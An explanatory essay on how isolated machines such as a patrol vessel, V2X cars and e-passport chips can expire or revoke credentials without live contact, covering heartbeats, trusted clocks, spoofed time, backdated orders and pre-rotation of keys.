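Armed forces have long limited each key's period of use, called its cryptoperiod. A unit that will be out of contact for several periods has to carry the later keys with it, and an enemy could capture them. In the Second World War, German radio operators had printed lists of daily settings for the Enigma cipher machine, and when the British captured a list they could use it until it ran out.

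In April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew did not have time to destroy all the secret material on board, so the United States replaced keys that the capture might have exposed. Replacing keys before they expire protects only the units that can receive the new ones. A unit out of contact has to keep using its old keys until they expire.

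These cases mostly involve secret keys that the sender and receiver share. A vessel that checks signatures carries only public keys, and a vessel that checks hash chains carries only the last number of each chain. An enemy who captured such a vessel couldn't use what it carried to command the others. He would have to attack the commander's store of keys on shore. If that store held a separate private key for each of the 60 days, copying it would give him the later keys too, as capturing the Enigma list did. Short key lifetimes help only if the thief can't take the later keys at the same time.

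### Shorter certificates on the web

Some widely used systems have relied on short lifetimes for decades. Williams (2010), in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, notes that Kerberos, a system for logging in to company networks, has no revocation and makes up for it with short-lived tickets. He was replying to Ben Laurie, who described DNSSEC signatures the same way ("you don't revoke, you time out") but was nervous about having no revocation mechanism.

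The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in steps.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

In late 2026 the limit is therefore 200 days. Even the final limit of 47 days would leave a substantial need for revocation. A thief who stole a website's key just after the site had renewed a 47-day certificate could use the key for almost seven weeks against any browser that missed the revocation. On the patrol, a 47-day certificate issued at departure would cut the exposure window only from 50 days to 37.

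Let's Encrypt also offers, on request, certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. The Forum's rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates this short-lived. For a browser that gets no revocation data, the short lifetime protects better than stapling did, because a thief could replay an old "good" reply for up to ten days. Firefox, which refreshes its revocation list every 12 hours, can block a revoked certificate much sooner than a 160-hour certificate expires.

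In an earlier debate on the Forum's mailing list, *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, one participant objected that short-lived certificates would create "an un-revocable class of certificates for the first time". He preferred to combine a short lifetime with must-staple, since a stapled reply adds only a few hundred bytes. Let's Encrypt no longer offers that combination because it has shut down OCSP. He also argued that live status checks can reveal an attack to others even when they fail to protect the victim. The vessel can't make live checks, so it would lose little by relying on expiry alone for new orders.

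### When a credential lapses by accident

Expiry also stops machines when someone simply forgets to renew a credential. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play video from a phone on a television, stopped working for many users. A certificate in the chain that proved they were genuine Google products had expired after ten years. Google released a fix within days, but people who had reset their devices to try to repair them had to wait longer.

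Firefox had a similar failure in May 2019, when Mozilla let a certificate expire. Mozilla used the certificate to sign add-ons, the small programs that extend the browser. Firefox rechecked installed add-ons about once a day, so it disabled nearly all of them over the following hours. Mozilla sent out a replacement certificate in less than a day through a system it normally used for experiments, but users who had turned that system off for privacy had to wait for a new version of the browser.

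Nobody had stolen a key in either case, and both companies could repair the damage over the internet. A vessel with the same fault would stay broken until its next contact. The ten-year certificate shows that long lifetimes don't prevent such failures. Staff who renew a certificate every day will find a fault in the renewal process almost immediately, but a fault in a process they use once a decade can go unnoticed until the certificate expires.

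The Firefox failure also disabled NoScript, an add-on that blocks potentially dangerous code on websites, in Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity. A vessel could similarly lose its collision-avoidance software if it checked the software's certificate at every start and refused to run the software after the certificate expired. The owner can avoid this by having the vessel check that certificate only when it installs the software, and by giving short lifetimes only to orders and to permissions the vessel can safely lose.

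## Can a machine be made to drop its credentials when it stops hearing from the authority?

If a vessel's authority has an end date set before departure, the vessel stops on that day whether or not anyone has revoked the authority. A heartbeat, which is a regular signed message, can push that date back. Each time the vessel receives one, its authority runs for a few more days, and if the messages stop, the authority lapses. Engineers have worked out the details mostly for cars, which need to stop trusting a bad sender within minutes and often have patchy coverage.

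### Cars that keep changing their names

Cars with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second so that others nearby can avoid a collision. In *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2008), Papadimitratos, Buttyan and colleagues warn that a single compromised car could spread false hazard warnings to traffic in both directions, or pose as an emergency vehicle so that others give way. Cars therefore sign their messages. If a car always signed with the same key, anyone with a few radio receivers could track its driver. Each car therefore carries many certified keys, called pseudonyms, that don't identify it, and switches to a new one after a short time.

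Here the car that the authority wants to stop holds the signing key and the other cars are the verifiers, whereas on the patrol the commander held the key and the vessel was the verifier. Revoking the car's key is more like ending a vessel's standing authority, because in both cases the authority wants a machine to lose a permission it already carries.

One way to revoke a car's credentials is to send all the other cars a revocation list. But if nobody can link a car's pseudonyms to each other, the list needs a separate entry for each pseudonym. *Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* cites an estimate that such a list could grow to 2.2 GB. The American design publishes one value per revoked car that lets other cars recognise all its pseudonyms, but this slows down the check on every message.

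A full revocation list can also take longer to arrive than a car's trip lasts. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2018) notes that Americans commute for about 46 minutes a day on average, and proposes sending each car only the entries that apply to its region during its trip. In the paper's evaluation, 95% of the cars in a region 50 km by 50 km received the latest list within 15 seconds.

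The European design instead uses passive revocation, in which the authority refuses to issue the car new pseudonym certificates and lets the old ones expire. This needs no list, but the car can keep using its preloaded certificates until they run out, so a car with three weeks' worth can send false warnings for three more weeks. Preloading fewer certificates shortens that period, but every honest car then has to connect more often to get new ones.

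*IFAL*, by Verheul, Hicks and Garcia, reduces what a car has to download. The factory loads the certificates in advance, but the car can't use them until it receives a short activation code, for example by text message. To revoke the car, the authority stops sending codes. The car can still use any certificates it has already activated, so the delay before revocation takes full effect now depends on how often codes arrive. Verheul and colleagues mention that a garage could deliver the codes when it services the car, in which case the delay might last until the next service.

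### An order the car can block

*REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues, 2015) has the authority broadcast a self-revocation order that names one pseudonym. Every car receives the order, but only the car holding that pseudonym responds, by revoking all its pseudonyms. A trusted component, a protected part of the car's electronics, enforces this. Other cars don't need a revocation list, and the authority never learns whose pseudonyms were revoked.

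Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols*, checked the scheme with Tamarin, a program that searches for a sequence of events that would break a protocol, or proves that there is none. They found that in the simplest version, a car that had changed its pseudonym and deleted the old one no longer recognised an order addressed to the old one. Förster and colleagues had already noticed this and designed a second version, in which each pseudonym includes an encrypted token that only its own car can decrypt. Whitefield and colleagues found that in this version anyone could forge the car's confirmation, because the authority had no key to check it with. The authority could then believe it had stopped a car that was still sending. They fixed this by adding another key pair to each pseudonym, and used Tamarin to confirm that the new version had all the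 properties they had set out to prove.

Their model assumed, however, that a car cannot ignore an order to self-revoke. In practice the order reaches the trusted component through the car's ordinary computer, which allows a freeze attack inside the car. As Khodaei and Papadimitratos point out, an attacker who controls incoming messages can keep the order from the component, which then goes on signing.

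Förster and colleagues also suggested sending regular keep-alive messages and having the component delete its credentials if none arrived for a long time. But they described this only informally, and an attacker could pass on the keep-alive messages while dropping the revocation orders. Whitefield and colleagues left keep-alive messages to future work.

### The order and the time in one message

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) removes this option by putting the revocation list and the time in the same signed message, called a heartbeat. The car's trusted component holds its keys and signs its messages, and the ordinary computer can't read the keys. The component has no trusted clock, because an attacker may control the car's clock, so it takes the time from the heartbeats.

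Let *T* be the greatest age that the system tolerates in a message. The scheme works as follows:

1. The authority regularly broadcasts a heartbeat, which contains the time and a list of pseudonyms awaiting revocation.
2. The component checks the signature and rejects the heartbeat if its timestamp is more than *T* behind the component's own time.
3. If the heartbeat's timestamp is later than the component's time, the component moves its time forward to match.
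4. If the list includes one of the component's own pseudonyms, the component stops signing.
5. The component puts its current time on every message it signs, and other cars reject a message whose timestamp is more than *T* behind their own time.
6. If the component receives any message, from the authority or another car, with a timestamp more than *T* ahead of its own time, it revokes itself.

An attacker who passes on the heartbeat naming his car loses his credentials. If he blocks it, the component's clock stops, and other cars soon reject everything he sends.

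Suppose that *T* is 30 seconds and the authority revokes a car at noon. The attacker passes on the last heartbeat issued before the revocation and blocks all later ones, so none of his messages can have a timestamp after 12:00:00. Another car accepts them until its own time passes 12:00:30. That car may itself be up to 30 seconds behind the authority, so the correct time could by then be 12:01:00. In general, the longest time from the revocation to the last accepted message is

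*T*_eff = 2*T*.

A pseudonym has to stay on the list only for a period *T*. After that, any heartbeat that would bring the attacker's component up to date is more than *T* ahead of the component's time, and triggers step 6. This keeps the list short. Scopelliti and colleagues calculated that in a network with 800 pseudonyms, where a fifth of the participants kept provoking revocations, the list would have fewer than 17 entries 99.99% of the time.

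Step 6 can also apply to an honest car that has been out of coverage. The car then can't sign messages until the authority restores it.

### What Tamarin proved

Scopelliti and colleagues modelled an attacker who can read, delay, drop and replay any message but can't break the cryptography. He controls everything in the car except the trusted component, and he can't attack that physically. The authority is honest. Under these assumptions, and for any *T* above zero, Tamarin proved two statements about an authority that revokes a car at time *t*_rev:

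- No receiver accepts a message from the revoked car once the receiver's own time has passed *t*_rev + *T*.
- The revoked component never processes a heartbeat with a timestamp later than *t*_rev + *T*.

The first statement refers to the receiver's time, which can lag behind the correct time. The researchers got the bound of 2*T* by also assuming that honest cars are never more than *T* behind the authority. If someone jams an honest car for longer than *T*, its time can stand still too, and it might accept a revoked car's messages after the bound has passed.

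They also modelled a version in which the component does have a trusted clock. It then revokes itself when

*t*_now > *t*_last + *T*,

where *t*_last is the timestamp of the newest heartbeat it has received. An attacker can't gain time by storing heartbeats and delivering them late, because the count starts from the timestamp, not from the delivery. For this version Tamarin proved the bound of 2*T* directly, and also that the component does nothing at all after *t*_rev + *T*. The proof assumes that all clocks agree perfectly. Any drift between them has to be added to the bound.

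### The simulation

Scopelliti and colleagues simulated 400 cars for two hours on a cluster of servers to see how long revocation usually takes. The cars had no trusted clocks, *T* was 30 seconds, and a tenth of the cars were malicious. The authority issued a heartbeat every second, but the roadside transmitter dropped 40% of them and delayed another 40%. The authority revoked a pseudonym every ten seconds, producing more than 600 revocations for each kind of attacker.

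| What the malicious car's computer does | Time from revocation to the last accepted message |
|---|---|
| Passes on every heartbeat | Median 17 seconds |
| Blocks heartbeats that list its own pseudonyms | Median 32 seconds, 99% within 40 seconds |
| Does the same, but other cars also refuse pseudonyms on the latest list | Median 20 seconds |
| Can't read the heartbeats because the authority encrypts them, so passes on only one every 30 seconds | Rarely more than 30 seconds |

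Even a car that forwarded every heartbeat took 17 seconds to revoke, partly because other cars accept messages up to 30 seconds old. Revocations rarely took close to the 60-second limit, because honest cars seldom fell far behind even when most heartbeats were late or missing.

These times leave out cars whose last accepted message came before the revocation. Such cars were more common with encrypted heartbeats, because the attacker had to guess which ones to block and sometimes disabled his own car. The cars also exchanged random data under a simplified protocol that the researchers say may not be practical on real roads. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the scheme tolerates lost messages, but it doesn't test how radio coverage varies as cars move.

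### From seconds to days

Only the version with a clock would work for standing authority. In the version without one, the revoked car's component may go on signing forever, and the scheme works because other cars ignore its messages. Being ignored wouldn't stop a vessel on patrol, which doesn't need anyone to accept its messages. Without a trusted clock, the time on the vessel's component would stop at the last heartbeat, and the component would never detect that five days had passed.

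The limit also has to be much longer. The largest *T* that Scopelliti and colleagues considered was 15 minutes, and their conference slides list continuous connectivity as a requirement. A car that is offline for longer than *T* has to authenticate itself to the authority again. A vessel can't do that at sea, so its *T* has to cover the longest silence the mission must tolerate, as with any other expiring permission. On a 60-day patrol with no contact at all, *T* has to be 60 days, and a heartbeat then offers no advantage over a fixed expiry date.

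A heartbeat helps if the vessel can at least receive messages. Suppose shore broadcasts one every day by long-range radio and *T* is five days. If shore revokes the vessel's authority on day 10, the next heartbeat to arrive ends it. If someone on board or nearby blocks every heartbeat after the revocation, the authority lapses on day 15. The exposure window for standing authority is then at most five days instead of 50.

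Encrypting the heartbeats could shorten this further if the attacker controls the vessel's main computer. He can't tell which heartbeat contains the revocation, so any he passes on could stop the vessel, but he has to pass on at least one every five days. If he keeps to that minimum and shore revokes at a random moment, the vessel stops two and a half days later on average.

Accidental lapses are a bigger problem for vessels than for cars. In the simulation, a car had to miss 30 heartbeats in a row to fall 30 seconds behind. If each heartbeat independently has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing a given run of 30 is about one in a trillion. At the same loss rate, a vessel that expects one heartbeat a day and drops its credentials after missing five in a row would drop them by accident on about three in ten 60-day patrols. Sending heartbeats every hour, with the same five-day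 limit, would almost eliminate lapses from scattered losses, but not those from a storm that stops the transmitter for a week.

### Jamming as a way to stop the vessel

A heartbeat also lets an enemy end the vessel's patrol without stealing a key, by jamming its radio for five days. A vessel that follows a preloaded plan until the plan's end date isn't vulnerable to this because it doesn't need to receive anything.

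Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that their scheme probably adds no harm during jamming, because a jammed car is cut off from the network whatever credentials it has. That is reasonable for cars, since a car without V2X credentials can still drive and its driver loses only the warnings. But a vessel that loses its standing authority may have to abandon its mission, although the owner can choose in advance what it does instead.

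The jammer has to block every heartbeat, since one that gets through restarts the count. Papadimitratos and colleagues expect attackers on the road to have limited range and affect only part of the network, so a moving car will often drive out of reach. But at sea, a hostile ship could follow the vessel for days. An enemy could also attack the shore transmitter, which would stop every vessel that depends on it. Like revocation notices, heartbeats can travel through several transmitters or from vessel to vessel, which Scopelliti and colleagues suggest for cars in rural areas.

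Raising *T* makes jamming harder but lets a revoked vessel carry on for longer, so no setting protects well against both jamming and a coup. An owner who expects jamming will want a long limit, while one who is more worried about a coup will want a short one.

### Keeping the timer out of reach

The proof covers only what the trusted component does. If the timer runs on the same computer as the patrol software, anyone who controls that software can reset or remove the timer. The component therefore needs its own processor, memory and clock, which the patrol software must not be able to change. *Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* describes how to build part of this on a TPM, a standard security chip. Each pseudonym has a bit in a protected register that marks it as revoked, another bit revokes them all, and the chip changes a bit only on an order signed by the right authority.

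The heartbeat must also use a different key from the commander's orders. Otherwise, a thief who copied the command key could extend the vessel's authority. *Revoke and Let Live* (2012) proves a related property for small devices whose keys expire. Once enough time has passed after a theft, the system is secure again, because the thief can't use the stolen key to extend that key's validity or to obtain other keys.

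The component also has to control something the vessel can't work without. For cars in V2X this is the signing key, because other cars ignore unsigned messages. A ship's engine normally runs without checking any signature, so deleting a key wouldn't stop it. The owner could install motor controllers that obey only commands signed by the component. Commands cross the vessel in a fraction of a second, so the controllers could reject any more than a second old, and the exposure window would be close to *T* instead of 2*T*. An enemy who boarded the vessel could still rewire the motors, and Scopelliti and colleagues likewise exclude physical attacks on the component.

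The activation codes in IFAL suggest another approach, which doesn't need a trusted clock. The owner could encrypt each week of the patrol plan under a separate key and broadcast that key only when the week begins. If the owner revoked the plan on day 10, the vessel would never receive the key for the week starting on day 14, and resetting its clock wouldn't decrypt that week's plan. Jamming would stop this vessel too. The method also works only if the vessel needs the plan. A vessel whose software can work out its own route could carry on without it, so the owner would still have to put the motors under the component's control.

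## How does an isolated machine know that a credential has expired?

A certificate's end date stops a thief only if the vessel's clock is right when the vessel checks the date. If the clock is slow, the vessel keeps accepting certificates after they expire, and if it is fast, the vessel rejects the commander's certificates while they are still valid.

### Drift, resets and false time

Ordinary drift is harmless here. A common quartz oscillator may run fast or slow by about 20 parts per million, which over a 60-day patrol adds up to

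60 × 86,400 × 0.00002 ≈ 104 seconds.

An owner who accepts freshness proofs up to two days old can ignore an error of this size.

A reset is more serious. If the vessel loses power and the clock's backup battery is flat, the clock may restart at its factory setting or at the last date someone saved. Many machines then correct their clocks from navigation satellites, which broadcast the time along with positioning data. These signals are very weak when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them.

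In The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), Ken Munro, founder of the British security company Pen Test Partners, tells Reuters that false signals sent the clocks on a Western airline's aircraft forward by years. The aircraft lost its encrypted communications, and engineers needed weeks to reset its systems by hand. The company's *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) explains that many satellite receivers will move their clocks forward, for instance to add a leap second, but not back, so they can't undo a false jump into the future. It describes the aircraft's certificates as "not even valid yet", but a clock that is years fast would make them look expired. Both accounts come from the same company and neither names the airline, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

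The table applies the two-day rule on day 20 of the patrol. The thief's newest freshness proof is from day 10. The commander has a replacement key and attaches a proof from day 20.

| Vessel's clock on day 20 | Thief's order | Commander's order |
|---|---|---|
| Right to within 104 seconds | Refuses | Obeys |
| Reads day 10, because a fault on day 10 reset it to day 0 | Obeys | Refuses, because the proof is dated ten days ahead |
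| Five years fast | Refuses | Refuses |

With the slow clock, the vessel obeys the wrong person and refuses the right one. With the fast clock, the patrol plan also expires at once. The slow clock is easier to repair. The authority would not normally date a proof in the future, so a validly signed proof from day 20 is good evidence that the clock is slow, and the vessel could set its clock forward to day 20.

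### The passport chip's date

The chip in an electronic passport can't keep a clock, because it has no battery and runs on power from the reader. In many countries it holds the owner's fingerprints, which it should release only to authorised inspection terminals. *Advanced Security Mechanisms for Machine Readable Travel Documents* (TR-03110, 2008), a guideline from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), sets out how the chip checks whether a terminal is authorised.

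A terminal sends the chip a chain of certificates. The passport's home country certifies an office that manages terminals, such as a border police force at home or abroad, and the office certifies each terminal. The chip stores a date, which starts as the day the passport was prepared for its owner. In the guideline's example procedure, the chip handles each certificate as follows:

1. It verifies the signature, and refuses the certificate if the signature is wrong.
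2. It compares the certificate's end date with the stored date, and refuses the certificate if the end date is earlier.
3. If the certificate's start date is later than the stored date, it moves the stored date forward to match.

Issuers must use the day they made a certificate as its start date. If they do, the stored date can fall behind the true date but never get ahead of it. Certificates for foreign terminals do not change the stored date, presumably so that another country's mistake can't corrupt it.

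In *A better time approximation scheme for e-passports*, Petrou, Ntantogian and Xenakis give typical lifetimes of one day to one month for a terminal's certificate and five to ten years for a passport. They point out that expiry is the only way to cancel a terminal's certificate, because the passport's chip can't fetch a revocation list. Suppose a thief steals a terminal whose certificate is valid for July 2023, and the passport's owner rarely travels.

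| Date | Event | Chip's response | Stored date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | Home country prepares the passport | – | 1 March 2023 |
| 10 June 2023 | Home border terminal, certificate valid 1–30 June 2023 | Accepts | 1 June 2023 |
| 20 December 2024 | Stolen home terminal, certificate valid 1–31 July 2023 | Accepts | 1 July 2023 |
| 5 January 2025 | Home border terminal, certificate valid 1–31 January 2025 | Accepts | 1 January 2025 |
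| 6 January 2025 | Stolen terminal again | Refuses | 1 January 2025 |

In December 2024 the chip accepts a certificate that expired almost 17 months earlier, because it has received no newer one. After that reading, the chip's stored date is still within the stolen certificate's lifetime, so the thief could read the passport again.

BSI acknowledges that an expired terminal may be able to read the data, and that rarely used passports are the most exposed. It adds that the attack is harder on these passports because the terminal must first read the printed page, which requires the owner's consent. But Petrou and colleagues note that owners also hand their passports to hotel receptionists and bank cashiers. They describe the same date rule in a later version of the protocol. BSI's *Advanced Security Mechanisms for Machine Readable Travel Documents and eIDAS Token* lists the guideline's newer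 versions as the technical basis for European passports.

A mistake in the other direction locks out honest terminals. Suppose the issuing office mistypes the year on the certificate used on 5 January 2025, so that the certificate runs from 1 to 31 January 2035. The signature is correct and the end date has not passed, so the chip accepts the certificate and moves its stored date to 1 January 2035. The next day it refuses an honest terminal whose certificate ends on 31 January 2025. It will refuse every correctly dated certificate that ends before 2035, by which time the passport will have expired. Rejecting start dates later than the chip's stored date would not help, because almost every new certificate has one. Border staff could still read the photograph, which needs no such certificate, but not the fingerprints.

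Petrou and colleagues propose that passports share dates through the terminals. A recently updated passport signs its date on the home country's behalf, the terminal stores it, and the next passport can adopt it. This would help travellers who pass the same terminals as people with more recently updated passports, but not those whose passports go unused. However, by the paper's formula, every passport with the same signer certificate gets the same signing key, so anyone who extracted that key from one chip could sign a date far in the future, and terminals would spread it to other passports.

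### Earliest and latest possible time

To confirm that a certificate is still valid, a machine has to establish that the time is no later than the certificate's end date. A signed date shows only that the time is at least as late as the date in the message, because the message may have been in transit for an hour or held by a thief for a year. A machine that relies on signed dates can therefore reject some expired certificates but can never be sure that one is still valid. The heartbeat scheme that needs no trusted clock has the same limitation, and it works only because other cars reject messages with old dates.

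Some security chips contain a counter that software can raise but not lower. The vessel could save the time in one every hour and, after a reset, restart its clock from the last saved value. The clock would then be behind by at most one hour plus the time it spent without power, and nobody could set it back to an earlier day. But like the passport chip and the satellite receivers, the vessel couldn't remove a false future date once it had saved one.

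For a single patrol, the simplest remedy is to count elapsed mission time. Shore staff start a timer at departure, when they can check the date, and the vessel accepts no corrections from outside. A timer gives a latest possible time as well as an earliest one. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, give the calculation for any clock with a known limit on its drift. If the clock was right to within σ seconds when someone last set it, and gains or loses at most φ seconds per second, then after *d* seconds the true time lies within

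±(σ + *d*φ)

of the clock's estimate. With σ at one second and φ at 20 parts per million, the margin on day 20 is about 36 seconds. The vessel can use satellite time when it falls within this margin and ignore it otherwise. It would then reject a jump of years, and a false signal inside the margin could do little harm to a two-day limit.

The timer needs its own battery, because it stops when it loses power. After an outage of unknown length, its reading is only the earliest time it could be. The owner has to decide in advance what the vessel does then. It can treat its authority as expired, in which case a power fault ends the patrol, or it can resume counting from where the timer stopped, in which case every expiry comes late by the length of the outage.

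### Asking for the time

A machine with a two-way link can request the time from a server. In the Roughtime protocol, the machine sends a random number, and the server signs a reply that covers that number, the time, and a margin of error. The server must have signed the reply after the machine generated the number, so an attacker can't replay an old reply.

The server may still give the wrong time, so the machine queries at least three servers run by different organisations, one after another, and then repeats the sequence. It computes the random number for each new request partly from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. If a later reply gives a time clearly before an earlier one, at least one server was wrong, and the machine can send the signed replies to others as proof. In March 2026 the internet's standards body approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol.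 McDonald (2026), in *Document Action*, describes its accuracy of about 10 seconds as good enough for checking certificates, including after a full restart.

A receive-only vessel can't send the random number. It could listen to signed time broadcasts from three independent stations and take the middle value, so one faulty or hostile station couldn't push its clock years ahead. But an attacker who records the broadcasts and plays them back late can still make the time appear earlier than it is.

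The vessel could also send the commander a random number and require an answer that includes a freshness proof from the issuing authority covering that number. The vessel then needs no date, only a timer to limit how long it waits. The commander's signature alone would not be enough, because a thief with the command key could produce it. In BSI's passport scheme, for example, the terminal signs a random number from the chip together with the passport's document number. This proves that the signature is new and meant for that passport, but the stolen terminal in the December 2024 example still passes the test because the thief has its private key.

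The two-way link can be slow. A boat could carry the number to shore and bring back the answer with the order, although at five days each way the exchange would take ten days. Numbers that the owner chose before departure don't work, because someone could have had the answers signed on any day since.

| Remedy | What it establishes | Works if the vessel can only receive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
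| Newest signed date | Earliest possible time | Yes | Falls behind in silence; one false future date locks out the commander |
| Counter that only goes up | Earliest possible time | Yes | Does not advance without power; can't undo a false future date |
| Elapsed mission time | Earliest and latest possible time | Yes | Loses the latest time if power fails |
| Roughtime | Current time, to within seconds | No | Needs several honest servers within reach |
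| Challenge answered through the authority | That the key was valid after the vessel asked | No | The vessel has to transmit, which may reveal its position |

On the 60-day patrol, the vessel can best judge expiry by its timer, with a counter as a backup after power loss. Signed dates that arrive with orders can correct a slow clock, but the vessel should refuse to set its clock past the latest time the timer allows.

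### Backdated orders

An accurate clock lets the vessel record when an order arrives, but not determine when someone signed it. On day 20 the thief can write an order, date it day 9, and attach the command key's certificate from day 9. His signature covers the date, but it proves only that the holder of the key chose that date.

The thief gains nothing by backdating an order under the two-day rule, because the vessel measures the proof's age when the order arrives. But the vessel also refuses orders that spend five days on a boat. An owner who wants to accept them may be tempted to have the vessel check whether the certificate was valid when the commander signed. If the vessel takes the signing date from the order, the thief can command it indefinitely by backdating orders.

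The same question comes up when contact resumes and the vessel has to decide which earlier orders to drop. The vessel can tell from its log that orders received before the theft were also signed before it. But if an order arrived on day 20, the log can't show whether the commander signed it on day 8 or the thief signed it that morning.

One defence is to number the orders and have the vessel refuse any number that isn't higher than the last. This stops the thief from resending the commander's old orders, but he can still write a new one with the next number. If he uses the number one billion, the vessel will refuse everything the commander sends afterwards. The authority can prevent this lockout by numbering the certificates for command keys too. The vessel then accepts only orders signed under the highest-numbered certificate it has received, and starts a new count of orders for each certificate.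 The first order signed with the replacement key also ends the thief's access.

An independent timestamp is a signed statement from a third party that it received the hash of an order at a certain time. The vessel accepts the order only if this time falls within the certificate's lifetime. Suppose the commander uses one-day certificates, so the thief's last one expires by day 11. If the thief writes an order on day 20 and dates it day 9, the timestamp service still dates it day 20, and the vessel refuses it. The vessel accepts an order the commander had timestamped on day 15, even if it takes five days to arrive by boat. But if the thief's certificate runs to day 60, the vessel also accepts his order timestamped on day 20, so timestamps are useful only with short-lived certificates.

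The thief might also steal the timestamp service's key. Ladd and Dansarie warn that anyone who steals the key a Roughtime server uses to sign its replies can sign any false time within that key's period of use, even after the period has ended. They suggest querying several servers, and a fleet owner could similarly require timestamps from two or three independent services.

Timestamps alone don't stop the thief from using an order that he wrote and had timestamped on day 10, before the revocation. He could keep it for weeks before delivering it. The vessel therefore needs a time limit on orders, say five days from the timestamp. The limit can't run from a date in the order, since the thief would write that date himself. The table gives the vessel's response to four orders from the thief. Unless it is a copy, each order carries the stolen key's certificate from the day in question and a number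 he chose.

| What the thief sends | Numbering only | Timestamp only | Timestamp and five-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 20, a copy of the commander's order from day 5, which the vessel already has | Refuses | Obeys | Refuses |
| On day 20, a new order dated day 9 | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
| On day 20, an order he had timestamped on day 10 | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| On day 12, an order he had timestamped on day 10 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

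The last row is the familiar price of accepting orders by slow boat.

All three defences work on a vessel that can receive messages but not send them, because the sender collects the timestamps on shore. Numbering requires memory that survives a loss of power, and the time limit requires a running timer, but the timestamp check requires neither. Even a vessel whose clock has stopped can refuse the falsely dated order from day 20 by comparing the signed time in the timestamp with the end date in the certificate.

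## Which revocation conditions can be loaded in advance, and what should the machine do once they are met?

Before the vessel loses contact, the owner can load rules that later end or narrow a key's authority. An end date is one such preloaded condition. The owner could also have the vessel accept only 20 orders from the commander's key, refuse any order to enter foreign waters, or stop obeying the key if somebody opens the hull.

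The vessel applies a preloaded revocation rule on its own, so no message has to get through. But the rule can only react to what the vessel observes. An opponent can fake the condition to make the vessel reject its rightful commander, or prevent the condition so that the vessel keeps accepting commands from someone who stole the key.

| Condition | Example | Can the vessel observe it? | Can an opponent fake it? | Can an opponent prevent it? |
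|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The key's authority ends on day 30 | Yes, while its timer runs | Only by setting the clock forward | Only by setting the clock back or stopping it |
| Number of uses | The key can sign 20 orders | Yes, if the count survives a power cut | A thief with the key can use up the orders | Only by resetting the counter on board |
| Place or type of action | The key can't send the vessel into foreign waters | The type, yes; the place, only if it knows its position | Place: with false navigation signals | Place: with false navigation signals |
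| Observed event | The key's authority ends if somebody opens the hull | Depends on the sensor | Often | Often |
| Named successor | The key's authority ends when its successor signs a message | Yes, from the signature | Only with the successor's private key | Yes, by blocking the message |

### Dates, counts, places and events

A date can narrow a key's authority in steps instead of ending it at once. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a design for military drones and sensors that lose their link, calls this authority decay. The machine has full authority for 24 hours after its last successful check with headquarters, reduced authority until 48 hours and minimal authority until 72. After that it may perform only essential functions. On the 60-day patrol, those limits would leave the vessel with only essential functions for 57 days, but the owner can choose longer limits.

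The design also covers a clock that resets to its factory date. If the clock shows a time before the mission began, the machine treats this as tampering, stops acting on its own and waits for someone to recover it. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* is a single-author preprint with no prototype, so nobody has yet tested these rules in practice.

A machine can enforce a limit on the number of orders with a counter and no clock. Someone who stole the key could use up the limit on trivial orders, leaving none for the commander. The owner can prevent this lockout by starting a new count for each replacement key.

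Limits on place and type of action work from the moment of the theft. If the commander's certificate never covered orders to enter foreign waters, the thief can't give one on day 9, before anyone on shore knows that he has the key. The same limit binds the commander. The owner can soften it by issuing one key for routine orders and keeping another in a safe for the rare order to leave the patrol area, so that a thief who copies the routine key can give only routine orders.

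To enforce a geographic limit, the vessel must be able to determine its position, and a nearby transmitter can imitate satellite signals. Good inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the vessel's motion, drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour. After a day without outside corrections, it can still reveal a false jump of 100 miles in the satellite position, but after a week its error may exceed that.

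Observed events vary most in reliability. A switch on the hull can fail in a storm, and an intruder who knows about it can cut through the hull somewhere else. The owner should look for an event that only a thief or a serious mistake on shore would cause. One candidate is the arrival of two different orders with the same number, both validly signed with the command key. If the commander never reuses a number, two people must have the key, and the vessel can suspend it until a replacement arrives. A thief can trigger the suspension deliberately, but it is still correct because he has the key. He can avoid it by choosing a number the commander hasn't reached and blocking the commander's later orders. The rule is most useful between theft and discovery, while the commander is still signing with the stolen key.

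### Committing to the next key

Handover to a named successor has the best protection against faking, provided the owner chooses the successor before the theft. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing keys without a central authority, calls its method pre-rotation. On the patrol it would work as follows:

1. Before departure, the owner creates two key pairs. The vessel stores the first public key, *K*₁, and only a hash of the second, *K*₂. The private half of *K*₂ goes into a safe.
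2. The commander signs orders with the private half of *K*₁.
3. To replace *K*₁, the owner sends the vessel the public key *K*₂ and a hash of a third key, *K*₃, in a message signed with the private half of *K*₂.
4. The vessel hashes *K*₂ and compares the result with the stored hash. If the two match and the signature is valid, it drops *K*₁, obeys *K*₂ from then on, and stores the hash of *K*₃.

A thief who copies *K*₁ can sign orders with it, but he can't appoint a successor, because any key he creates has a different hash. The hash also hides *K*₂ until the owner needs it, so someone with a computer powerful enough to work out private keys from public ones would have no public key to start from.

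Pre-rotation shortens the exposure window only if the rotation message arrives, so the owner still needs to limit how old freshness proofs can be. Like a revocation list, the rotation message can travel with the commander's next order.

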